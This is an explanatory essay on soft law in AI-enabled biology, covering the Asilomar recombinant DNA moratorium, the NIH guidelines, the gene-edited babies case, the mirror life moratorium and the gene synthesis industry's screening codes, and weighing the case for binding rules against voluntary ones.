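# Voluntary norms and codes of conduct for AI-enabled biology, and their limits

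## What soft law is and why AI-enabled biology relies on it

Most of the rules that restrain the misuse of AI in biology are voluntary. Scientists sign pledges, DNA manufacturers follow a shared protocol, AI companies publish safety promises, and international bodies issue guidelines. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written expectations of conduct that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Hard law consists of binding statutes, regulations and treaty duties. Some hard law applies in this field, including the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no verification system. But its drafters rarely had protein-design software or mail-order DNA in mind, and voluntary rules have filled much of the gap.

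### What the models do, and where a design becomes a thing

One of the two broad kinds of AI that biologists use is the biological AI model, which learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs molecules. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. With RFdiffusion, the user specifies a target that the protein should bind, and the model generates a structure to fit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews how far such tools have come. ESM3 generated a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, which learned from DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these proved viable in the laboratory.

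Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind leading chatbots and agents. They find and combine published findings, plan experiments, write analysis code and help troubleshoot failed experiments. The distinction between them and specialist tools is becoming less clear, since a general-purpose model can now operate those tools. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's model Claude autonomously designed new binding proteins, and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked.

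All of this is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm. So far, the measured gains are mostly in computer tasks. In one 2026 study that Chan and colleagues describe, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-relevant computer tasks as novices with only the internet. A randomised trial of 153 people found no significant improvement in novices' ability to complete laboratory work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and a later analysis argues that hands-on skill is a weaker barrier than such trials suggest, so the gap between computer and laboratory gains may have narrowed since.

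A designed protein is at first only a string of letters in a file. To make the protein, a laboratory needs DNA that encodes it, which it usually orders from a supplier, and cells or cell extracts that read the DNA and build the protein. Leading protein designers who signed a pledge on responsible AI in 2024 reasoned, in a passage quoted by the news site The Decoder, that a designed protein can do no harm until someone physically produces it, so DNA manufacture is the place to check. *Protein design meets biosecurity* (Baker and Church, 2024) likewise describes DNA manufacture as a key control point. Anyone with a computer can attempt a design, but a commercial DNA order passes through a company that sees both the sequence and the customer before the DNA is made. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks the order for a sequence of concern (a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen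 or toxin) and asks whether the buyer has a legitimate use for it.

Screening DNA orders leaves gaps. A benchtop synthesizer lets users make DNA in their own laboratory without ordering it from a supplier. Screening has also relied on resemblance to known hazards, and Baker and Church warn that wholly new proteins may resemble nothing in nature. They therefore want manufacturers to log every sequence they make, so that investigators could trace a new threat to its origin. An attacker may also not need synthetic DNA at all, and screening leaves that route to other controls. The review *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) notes that past incidents, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly involved natural agents or slightly modified ones.

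### Three scales instead of two boxes

Rules range from soft to hard by degrees. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures them on three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds someone. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The scales vary independently. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on European security, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was binding and precise but gave third parties little power to enforce it. In this scheme, a rule is hard when it scores high on all three scales, or at least on obligation and delegation.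 Soft law in the everyday sense scores low on those two, whatever its precision.

Three instruments from biology range from a voluntary pledge to a statute. Signatories of the 2024 protein design pledge promised to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm", as quoted in UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. They also accepted narrower duties to report concerning research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, has a common protocol for screening sequences and customers, keeping records and flagging suspect orders, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The statute is China's Biosecurity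 Law of 2021. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) summarises two of its provisions, a duty to classify biotechnology research by risk and a ban on individuals possessing controlled biological equipment, with penalties of up to 10 million yuan.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design pledge (2024) | Low: a moral promise by individuals | Mixed: a very general promise beside a clear rule on buying DNA | Very low: signatories judge their own conduct |
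| IGSC screening protocol | Low in law, though members accept it on joining | Fairly high: it sets out steps for handling an order | Low: the companies it covers run the consortium |
| China's Biosecurity Law (2021) | High: it binds everyone within its scope | High for the equipment ban, lower for general duties | High: state authorities apply it and impose penalties |

The protocol is softer than the statute, yet it tells a supplier more exactly what to do on a Monday morning than many statutes would. Nor does the identity of the author settle how soft a rule is. Much soft law in AI-enabled biology is bottom-up, meaning that practitioners or companies began it, but governments write it too. The US health department's screening guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains to customers and manufacturers, takes the form of recommendations. (ASPR is the department's preparedness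 office.)

### How a norm spreads

A rule's place on the three scales reveals little about whether people believe they should follow it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) offers a better guide, a life cycle of norms drawn from the history of women's suffrage and the laws of war. A norm is a group's shared expectation, written or not, about how its members should behave. A code of conduct is a written list of duties that a profession, industry or event asks its members to accept, and it may or may not reflect a norm they hold.

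Norms emerge when a few committed people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others, usually with the support of an organisation. The signs of this stage are a text with named sponsors, a search for signatures, and open argument about whether the rule is right. The biologists who debated limits on recombinant DNA research at the 1975 Asilomar meeting were at this stage.

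If enough others accept the rule, a cascade may follow. Adoption speeds up, and newcomers join because they want to appear legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight followed in the next twenty years. One sign of a cascade is adoption by people who did not help write the text and face no local pressure to accept it. Excuses for not following a rule are also evidence that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt a need to explain why it kept land mines in Korea, which it would be unlikely to do if there were no norm against them. A DNA supplier publicly defending its decision not to screen would be the same kind of evidence.

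Once a norm is internalised, people stop arguing about it. Lecturers teach it as ordinary good practice, purchasing systems apply it by default, and people are surprised when someone breaks it. Finnemore and Sikkink say professional training plays a large part in this, so the curriculum of a biology or machine-learning degree is a reasonable place to look for internalisation.

Many norms never get that far, and the model has limits when applied to laboratories instead of states. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted a norm, but they had no theory of why, and the figure may not apply to companies. They add that some adopters are critical, meaning that the norm fails in its purpose without them. For DNA screening, the large suppliers are critical, but so, arguably, is the least scrupulous small one, since a buyer whom everyone else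 has turned away needs only one willing seller. A supplier that refuses to screen therefore partly undoes the screening done by others, whereas a country that denied women the vote did not undo women's suffrage in neighboring countries.

### How a rule without legal force changes behaviour

Voluntary norms influence scientists most obviously through reputation, because colleagues and journalists can later quote a pledge that a scientist signed in public. They also work less visibly through peer expectation, as when collaborators ask where the DNA came from or a new member of a laboratory copies what the others do. Both mechanisms depend on someone noticing whether a scientist follows the norm.

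Norms carry more force when funding or access depends on following them. A funder can make a voluntary practice a condition of its grants, as the White House did in November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that, under this policy, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. For grantees, the requirement is no longer soft law, because a statute against defrauding the government backs it, but privately funded laboratories can still ignore it. The owner of a tool or dataset can similarly impose conditions through managed access, which limits use to people whose identity and purpose have been checked.

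Contracts and customers can enforce a norm without any government. A licence can include the norm in its terms, and the owner may then sue or cut off a user who breaks them, even though the norm itself has no legal force. Buyers can also refuse to deal with sellers who don't follow the norm. Protein designers who keep the promise to buy only from suppliers that screen take their business away from those that don't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees the same pressure working across borders, since foreign firms may adopt screening without any treaty if they must screen to sell into the American market.

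Soft law can also matter in negligence cases, where a judge or jury decides whether the defendant took due care. Abbott and colleagues observe that legislators leave this standard vague and courts fill it in case by case. An industry protocol is plausible evidence of what a careful company does, although American courts do not treat industry custom as conclusive. A court can consider this evidence only after someone has suffered harm and brought a claim, which would be very late in the case of an engineered pathogen.

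Finally, a voluntary rule can be a model for a binding one. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill before the US Congress, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, much as IGSC members already do. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's supporters. Their support makes commercial sense, since a company that already pays for screening benefits when its rivals must pay too.

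### The case for soft law and the case against

The usual argument for soft law is speed. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could build poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) records that private groups had screening software ready for voluntary use by the mid-2000s. By comparison, the White House policy of November 2026 came 15 months after the deadline in the president's own executive order.

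AI-enabled biology also relies on soft law because the people who build a model or run a synthesis company usually know its risks before any regulator does. Even so, according to Chan and colleagues, neither developers nor policymakers have settled which capabilities are the most dangerous. A statute that fixed a list today could be wrong within a year, whereas the people who maintain a code can amend it at their next meeting. Soft law can also cross national borders. One analysis counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, far beyond the reach of any single legislature, while the protein design pledge drew signatures from more than 20 countries at its launch. *The convergence of AI and synthetic biology* (Groff-Vindman, Trump and colleagues, 2025) favours international soft law and codes of conduct in a field where national policies lag behind the technology and differ from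 one another.

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that uptake of DNA screening is uneven and that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, operate under no explicit mandate. Because screening costs money, a purely voluntary norm puts the firms that follow it at a disadvantage, including in rich countries. As NTI notes, the preamble to the US policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards.

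Vagueness makes matters worse, because nearly any project could pass or fail a test of "overall harm", depending on who applies it. The newsletter comment *Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research* welcomed the protein design pledge but judged it long on general principles and short on concrete actions. It added that the pledge might forestall onerous regulation, which a sceptic would see as a drawback. Abbott and colleagues identified the underlying problem in international affairs, which is that the actors a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves when courts and agencies are weak.

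The most serious objection to soft law is that its sanctions are weak. A breach often brings nothing worse than embarrassment, which will not deter someone who intends mass harm. Soft law can reach such a person only indirectly, through the suppliers and developers whose help they need, so it works only as well as the most careless supplier or developer. Calls for binding rules have therefore focused on DNA synthesis. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), life scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening. The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* also calls for mandatory screening and warns that a patchwork of state laws would be easy to evade.

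Soft law is most useful while nobody yet knows what to require, and least useful once the right precaution is known but works only if everyone takes it. DNA screening is probably close to the second case, although its methods still need work. Decisions about which biological AI models to publish are much further from it.

### Seven questions for any voluntary norm

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization. People can ignore a hard rule and follow a soft one, and only evidence about conduct shows which has happened. Signature counts are poor evidence, because they measure support at the moment of signing. Seven questions make it possible to compare one norm with another:

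1. Who wrote it, and does it apply to its own authors?
2. What exactly does it require people to do or refrain from doing?
3. Whom does it cover, and which important actors stand outside it?
4. Who checks conduct against it, and with what access to the facts?
5. What happens to someone who breaks it?
6. How far have people followed it in practice, and how does anyone know?
7. How does it connect to binding law, whether as a substitute, a supplement or a first draft?

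## Scientists' moratoria: recombinant DNA, germline editing and mirror life

A moratorium, an agreement not to do certain experiments, is the strictest voluntary norm a scientific field can adopt. Biologists have asked one another for moratoria on recombinant DNA (in 1974), gene-edited babies (from 2015) and mirror life (since 2024). People who argue that scientists can govern themselves usually cite the 1974 pause and the conference that followed at Asilomar in California. Commentators compared the protein designers' 2024 pledge with that precedent.

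### From the Berg letter to Asilomar

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put antibiotic-resistance genes into the bacterium *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and biologists worried that engineered ones might spread resistance, toxins or cancer-causing genes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg had already postponed his further work after a colleague objected, because he could not be certain his staff were safe.

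Participants at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to join its signatories in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or other cells. The signatories admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that worthwhile research would suffer. They included Cohen and Boyer, who were among those with the most to lose from the restraint. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder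 of biomedical research, to prepare guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

The National Library of Medicine calls the recombinant DNA moratorium the first in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. No inspectors checked laboratories, so the only evidence of full compliance is that no breach came to light.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, with several lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out four levels:

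| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and expected to be slight | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice, such as lab coats and no eating |
| Low | Creates new kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that may produce aerosols |
| Moderate | Could plausibly create an agent that causes disease or ecological damage | Negative air pressure, gloves, weakened host organisms |
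| High | Possible harm is severe | Airlocks, showers on exit, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

The meeting's most original idea was the weakened host, a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory and so provides a second barrier if physical containment fails. Participants still wanted to defer some experiments, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They described the scheme as provisional and urged scientists to follow it until national bodies had written their own codes.

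### How advice became a condition of funding

In December 1975, an NIH advisory committee finished a draft that turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, then insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented. NIH issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They kept four levels of physical containment, newly labelled P1 to P4, and added three biological levels. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

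Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* stresses that these were guidelines, not regulations, and that they mostly used the word "should". They had force because NIH could withhold money. Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the first version bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to comply. The White House also used funding in this way in 2026, when it attached conditions to grantees' purchases of DNA.

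The NIH Guidelines had no legal effect on private research or on research abroad, as the US Commerce Department confirmed in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*. Most companies chose to comply anyway, according to Johnson. But they had reason to be wary, because NIH had limited power to protect the commercial secrets they submitted for review, as Fredrickson concedes.

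With experience, many biologists concluded they had overestimated the danger, and NIH relaxed the rules. In 1981 it exempted most work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. That April David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. After months of argument, the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

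### Does Asilomar prove that self-governance works?

The recombinant DNA moratorium shows that a field can stop for a while. Scientists deferred experiments they wanted to do because of a hazard nobody had demonstrated, before any law required it. But the purely voluntary phase was short. Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 the agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists", which was one of his reasons for issuing the Guidelines quickly. Once he issued them, the scientists' self-restraint had a funder's backing.

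Conditions were also unusually favourable. The techniques were new and few laboratories had mastered them, so a single conference could gather most of the key people. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, and its researchers were used to taking direction from its committees. Scientists also gave up little by complying. The pause on most experiments lasted about seven months and the stricter rules were relaxed within a few years, so Asilomar did not test whether scientists would permanently give up a valuable line of research.

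Scientists also faced the threat of legislation, as members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes Senator Edward Kennedy's version, which would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day. Scientists lobbied hard against such bills, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The bills came too late to explain the 1974 pause, but they gave scientists a strong reason to make the Guidelines work. Some local governments did pass laws, although the National Library of Medicine states that none of the proposed federal, state or local controls became law. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, had passed an ordinance slightly stricter than the Guidelines,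 and Johnson records similar measures in several other places.

### Deliberate misuse and the absent public

The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), observed that the Asilomar agenda excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. The participants discussed the safety of the tools but not their possible uses. Critics also object to who took part. Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private, and GMWatch cites Baltimore's 1974 remark that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses".

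Defenders can point out that Fredrickson then held his public hearing, and that in December 1978 the government added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them from outside biology. They can also point to NIH's draft environmental statement of 1976, which gave possible deliberate misuse its own heading. In June 1982 the advisory committee considered a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but voted against it, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work.

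The reply about the public is fairly good, although outsiders arrived only after scientists had framed the problem as one of containment. The reply about misuse is weaker, because the convention binds states and reaches individual researchers only through the laws each state passes. An airlock also does little to stop someone who intends to take the organism outside. Asilomar set intent aside, which weakens it as a model for AI-enabled biology, where much of the worry is about intent.

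### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Changes made this early can pass to all later generations.

A norm against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo existed before He Jiankui did so. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) recount in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the organisers of an international summit in 2015 accepted laboratory research on embryos but opposed any pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad consensus. Chinese ethical guidelines of 2003 prohibited such pregnancies outright, but specified no charge or sentence for a breach. In 2017 a committee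 of the US National Academies made the norm less clear by concluding that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it called "necessarily vague". When a bioethicist pressed He Jiankui about these principles just after news of his experiment broke, he answered that he had complied with all the criteria.

Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019) reports that He Jiankui's publicist listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing. Several objected. Matthew Porteus, who had helped write the 2017 report, spent more than half an hour telling him why the plan was wrong and assumed that he had dissuaded him, but the trial was already under way. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello criticised the experiment when he learned of the pregnancy, and wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". In the end, a journalist exposed the project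 from an entry in a Chinese registry of clinical trials.

Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, notes that some of those who stayed silent cited uncertainty about He Jiankui's intentions. The norm covered what scientists should not do, but not how they should respond on learning that someone else was about to do it. Peer expectation works only if peers speak up, and in this case they mostly did so in private.

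He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). It also sentenced his two collaborators, Zhang Renli to two years in prison and Qin Jinzhou to 18 months, suspended. Three edited children had been born by then. Prosecutors showed that He's team had fabricated an ethics certificate, but the offence was illegal medical practice under Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which forbids practising medicine without a licence. A licensed doctor who did the same might have escaped that charge. China later changed its laws to cover such cases, adding an article to its Civil Code and making it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide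 and Beyond* dates the new crime to March 2021.

Baltimore, who chaired the 2018 summit on genome editing, called He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies a failure of self-regulation. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut blamed the Asilomar habit of letting small groups of scientists decide how society should govern them, which in his view had produced no clear red line. Members of the 2017 committee replied that they had also called for government regulation, and one of them, Alta Charo, doubted that a firmer prohibition would have stopped He. She is probably right, since the Chinese guidelines were firm and he ignored them. But a clearer line might have made it easier for the people around him to raise the alarm.

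The norm against heritable editing is now under commercial pressure. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that 70 countries ban the practice, but that researchers can now edit embryos far more precisely than before. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names several start-ups that want to use the technique in pregnancies. One founder has since launched Origin Genomics, which is testing gene editors designed with the help of AI, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Making babies this way remains illegal in the United States. But the norm has always rested partly on safety concerns, so it loses some of its force each time the technique improves. In 2021, the main international society for stem cell research had already moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

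### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror organism would reverse both. None exists, but some researchers had begun early work towards one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists called for that work to stop. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape and might fail to detect or clear a mirror bacterium. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to consume it. It could therefore spread through ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They add that containment would not be enough, because accidents happen and others could remove any built-in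 safeguard. Scientists at Asilomar, by contrast, trusted weakened organisms and good laboratories to make recombinant DNA research acceptable.

They propose that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders say publicly that they will not pay for attempts. They also want limits on key precursors, such as a complete mirror genome, and suggest monitoring purchases of some mirror-image materials. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

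Some of the signatories had hoped to build mirror bacteria. According to Mint's May 2026 opinion article *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, lead author Kate Adamala had been one of four principal investigators on a large US government grant for mirror-cell research. Researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a joint appeal against creating mirror life, Think Global Health reports. Signing an appeal is a weaker step for a funder than adding a clause to its grant terms, which would bind the people it funds. Follow-up meetings took place in Manchester, Paris and, in September 2026, Singapore.

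Mint's article judges that the moratorium on mirror life has held, and credits five conditions: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, there was no commercial investment, the community was small, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. The explanation is persuasive, and also helps explain the trouble over embryo editing, where investors have arrived. Biological AI models meet few of these conditions, since their developers are spread across dozens of countries and many work for companies. But two years of restraint over mirror life is weak evidence that the moratorium works, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November, puts the capability 10 to 30 years away. Such forecasts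 could prove too long, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* warned in October that AI is bringing the capability closer.

Open dissent is mostly about how large the risk is and how broad any ban should be. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), a Russian-language article from kz24.news, reports that British government science advisers stressed the uncertainty. Reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity, but might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, gave a workshop panel to "alternative perspectives" and asked how governance could keep up without "overhyping risks or stifling beneficial work". Few people, though, defend building a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, one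 of the 2024 signatories, as saying that almost everyone agrees it should not happen, but the article also finds that preventing it is proving difficult.

Supporters of the moratorium increasingly doubt that it is enough. Think Global Health argues that scientists must turn their concern into lasting policy, because restraint among researchers would not stop someone determined to cause harm once the technology was ready. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026. The Straits Times article calls for global rules and for screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, through which suppliers would help enforce a norm that scientists wrote.

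### Asilomar fifty years on

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy organised it with the Science History Institute. Its five themes included AI and biotechnology, pathogens research, and biological weapons, so misuse was on the agenda this time. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the worry that AI could greatly strengthen anyone trying to turn new biotechnology into a weapon.

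The meeting produced no common position on AI and biology or any other topic. Participants drafted separate statements, called entreaties. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that each needed at least 30 named supporters, roughly one participant in ten, to be published. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 passed. Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetic engineering, counts the lack of a joint statement as a failure. That is a little harsh, since the organisers had planned for many statements. However, a funder looking for rules on biological AI models would not find in the entreaties an agreed scale of risks and precautions like the one NIH took from the 1975 meeting.

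The choice of participants also drew criticism again. One of 50 invited "Next Generation Leaders" wrote, in an account that GMWatch published, that most participants effectively worked in biotechnology, despite the stated aim of gathering a diverse group.

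## The gene synthesis industry's screening codes

In the early 2000s, companies that make DNA to order began checking what their customers wanted to make and turning some of them away, though no law required it. This restricted other people's work, whereas scientists who join a moratorium give up some of their own experiments. Blue Heron Biotechnology, founded in Washington State in 2001, at first checked only who its customers were, and began checking the sequences they ordered after the September 11 and anthrax attacks. *Double-Edged DNA*, a 2010 article by Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by the mid-2000s many American and European suppliers screened orders, each by its own method, while a few refused to.

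### Two codes in one month

Seven suppliers formed a consortium in 2006 to make their methods consistent, but it relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. Five German companies then founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in 2007 and circulated a draft code of conduct the following year.

In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare each order with a predetermined list of dangerous sequences and no human expert would review the close matches. Other firms objected that this was weaker than their existing screening, and by September the proposal's supporters had backed down.

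The IASB finished its code in November 2009 at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) sets out the main duties. A supplier had to determine whether each gene ordered was associated with a pathogen. If it was, an expert had to assess the risk, and if the risk was real, the supplier could fill the order only for a legitimate customer who could show a benevolent purpose. Lok reports in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that participants also argued about whether suppliers should try to work out what a requested gene does. The code left that decision to each company.

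Two weeks later, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the IGSC and its own Harmonized Screening Protocol. The five companies estimated that together they held about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

| | IASB code | IGSC protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Open to any firm that wished to take part | Five large suppliers, in private |
| Sequence check | Every gene order, for any association with a pathogen | Every gene order in full, and the proteins it could encode, against a pathogen database and public databanks |
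| Flagged order | An expert assesses the risk, and the customer must show a benevolent purpose | An expert reviews the order and the supplier looks harder at the customer |
| Proof of compliance | A planned public seal and yearly certification, perhaps with test orders | Membership of the consortium |
| Control of technical details | An outside expert group | The member companies |

Tucker found the two texts remarkably similar in substance. He says the IGSC protocol requires companies to refuse and report suspicious orders, but the founders only reserved the right to do both in their announcement, published in Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009).

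The companies disagreed mainly over who would control the codes. Blue Heron and GENEART declined to sign the IASB code because it gave key technical decisions to experts who did not answer to the companies. Smaller firms worried that only IGSC members would have a say in later changes to the IGSC code. Blue Heron's chief scientific officer, John Mulligan, told Lok that screening would end up much the same whichever code each company chose.

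Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped to write the IASB code, expected the standard with the most adherents to win, and the IGSC's did. The IASB had its five members and one early recruit, Generay Biotech of Shanghai, while the IGSC's members held most of the market from the first day. The date the IASB code fell out of use is poorly documented. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed suppliers in late 2023 about the rules their procedures were based on. The common answers were government lists, American guidance and the IGSC protocol, but not the IASB code. The code's plan for yearly certification, which would have given outsiders some way to check compliance, disappeared with it.

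### What happens to an order

IGSC members now work under version 3.0 of the protocol, which they adopted in September 2024. Each company runs the checks itself or hires a contractor. No two companies seem to screen in exactly the same way, but the sequence of steps is fairly standard.

The supplier establishes who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation with a legitimate use for synthetic DNA. Some suppliers do this before accepting any order. SynBioBeta's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018) describes a version of the protocol under which members sell only to validated end users, which excludes resellers, and supply sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins only to verified government, university and industrial laboratories doing legitimate research.

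Software compares the order with the consortium's database, which combines several governments' control lists, and with public databanks of known sequences. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that version 3.0 covers every sequence of at least 200 base pairs (the paired "letters" of DNA), and that this minimum is due to fall to 50 by 2026. In 2023, only six of the IGSC organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed still used 200 as their lower limit. The rest already screened shorter sequences or everything.

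A person reviews each match, because a match does not prove danger. Many flags concern import or export licences. For the others, the supplier asks what the customer intends to do and whether the laboratory has suitable safety arrangements. Tucker reports that in July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory asked Blue Heron to synthesise 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever and had first been detected in Zambia the year before. Blue Heron's reviewers concluded that the laboratory probably wanted the genes for vaccine work, and the company filled the order.

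If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier refuses the order. A good history does not exempt a customer from these checks, and none of the suppliers in Kane and Parker's study kept a list of customers it would automatically trust with any sequence of concern. Members must keep their records for eight years, a period Tucker links to the American time limit for bringing an indictment. All but one of the organisations interviewed kept them at least that long.

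Kane and Parker consider reporting the greatest vulnerability they found, although many companies explained that they had never had anything to report. Seven respondents knew they could take a concern to the FBI, but only four of them were certain that their company's procedure called for it. The IGSC has a channel for members to warn one another about suspicious orders, but using it is voluntary, and only one member mentioned it unprompted. Reporting matters because a refused buyer whom nobody reports is free to try elsewhere.

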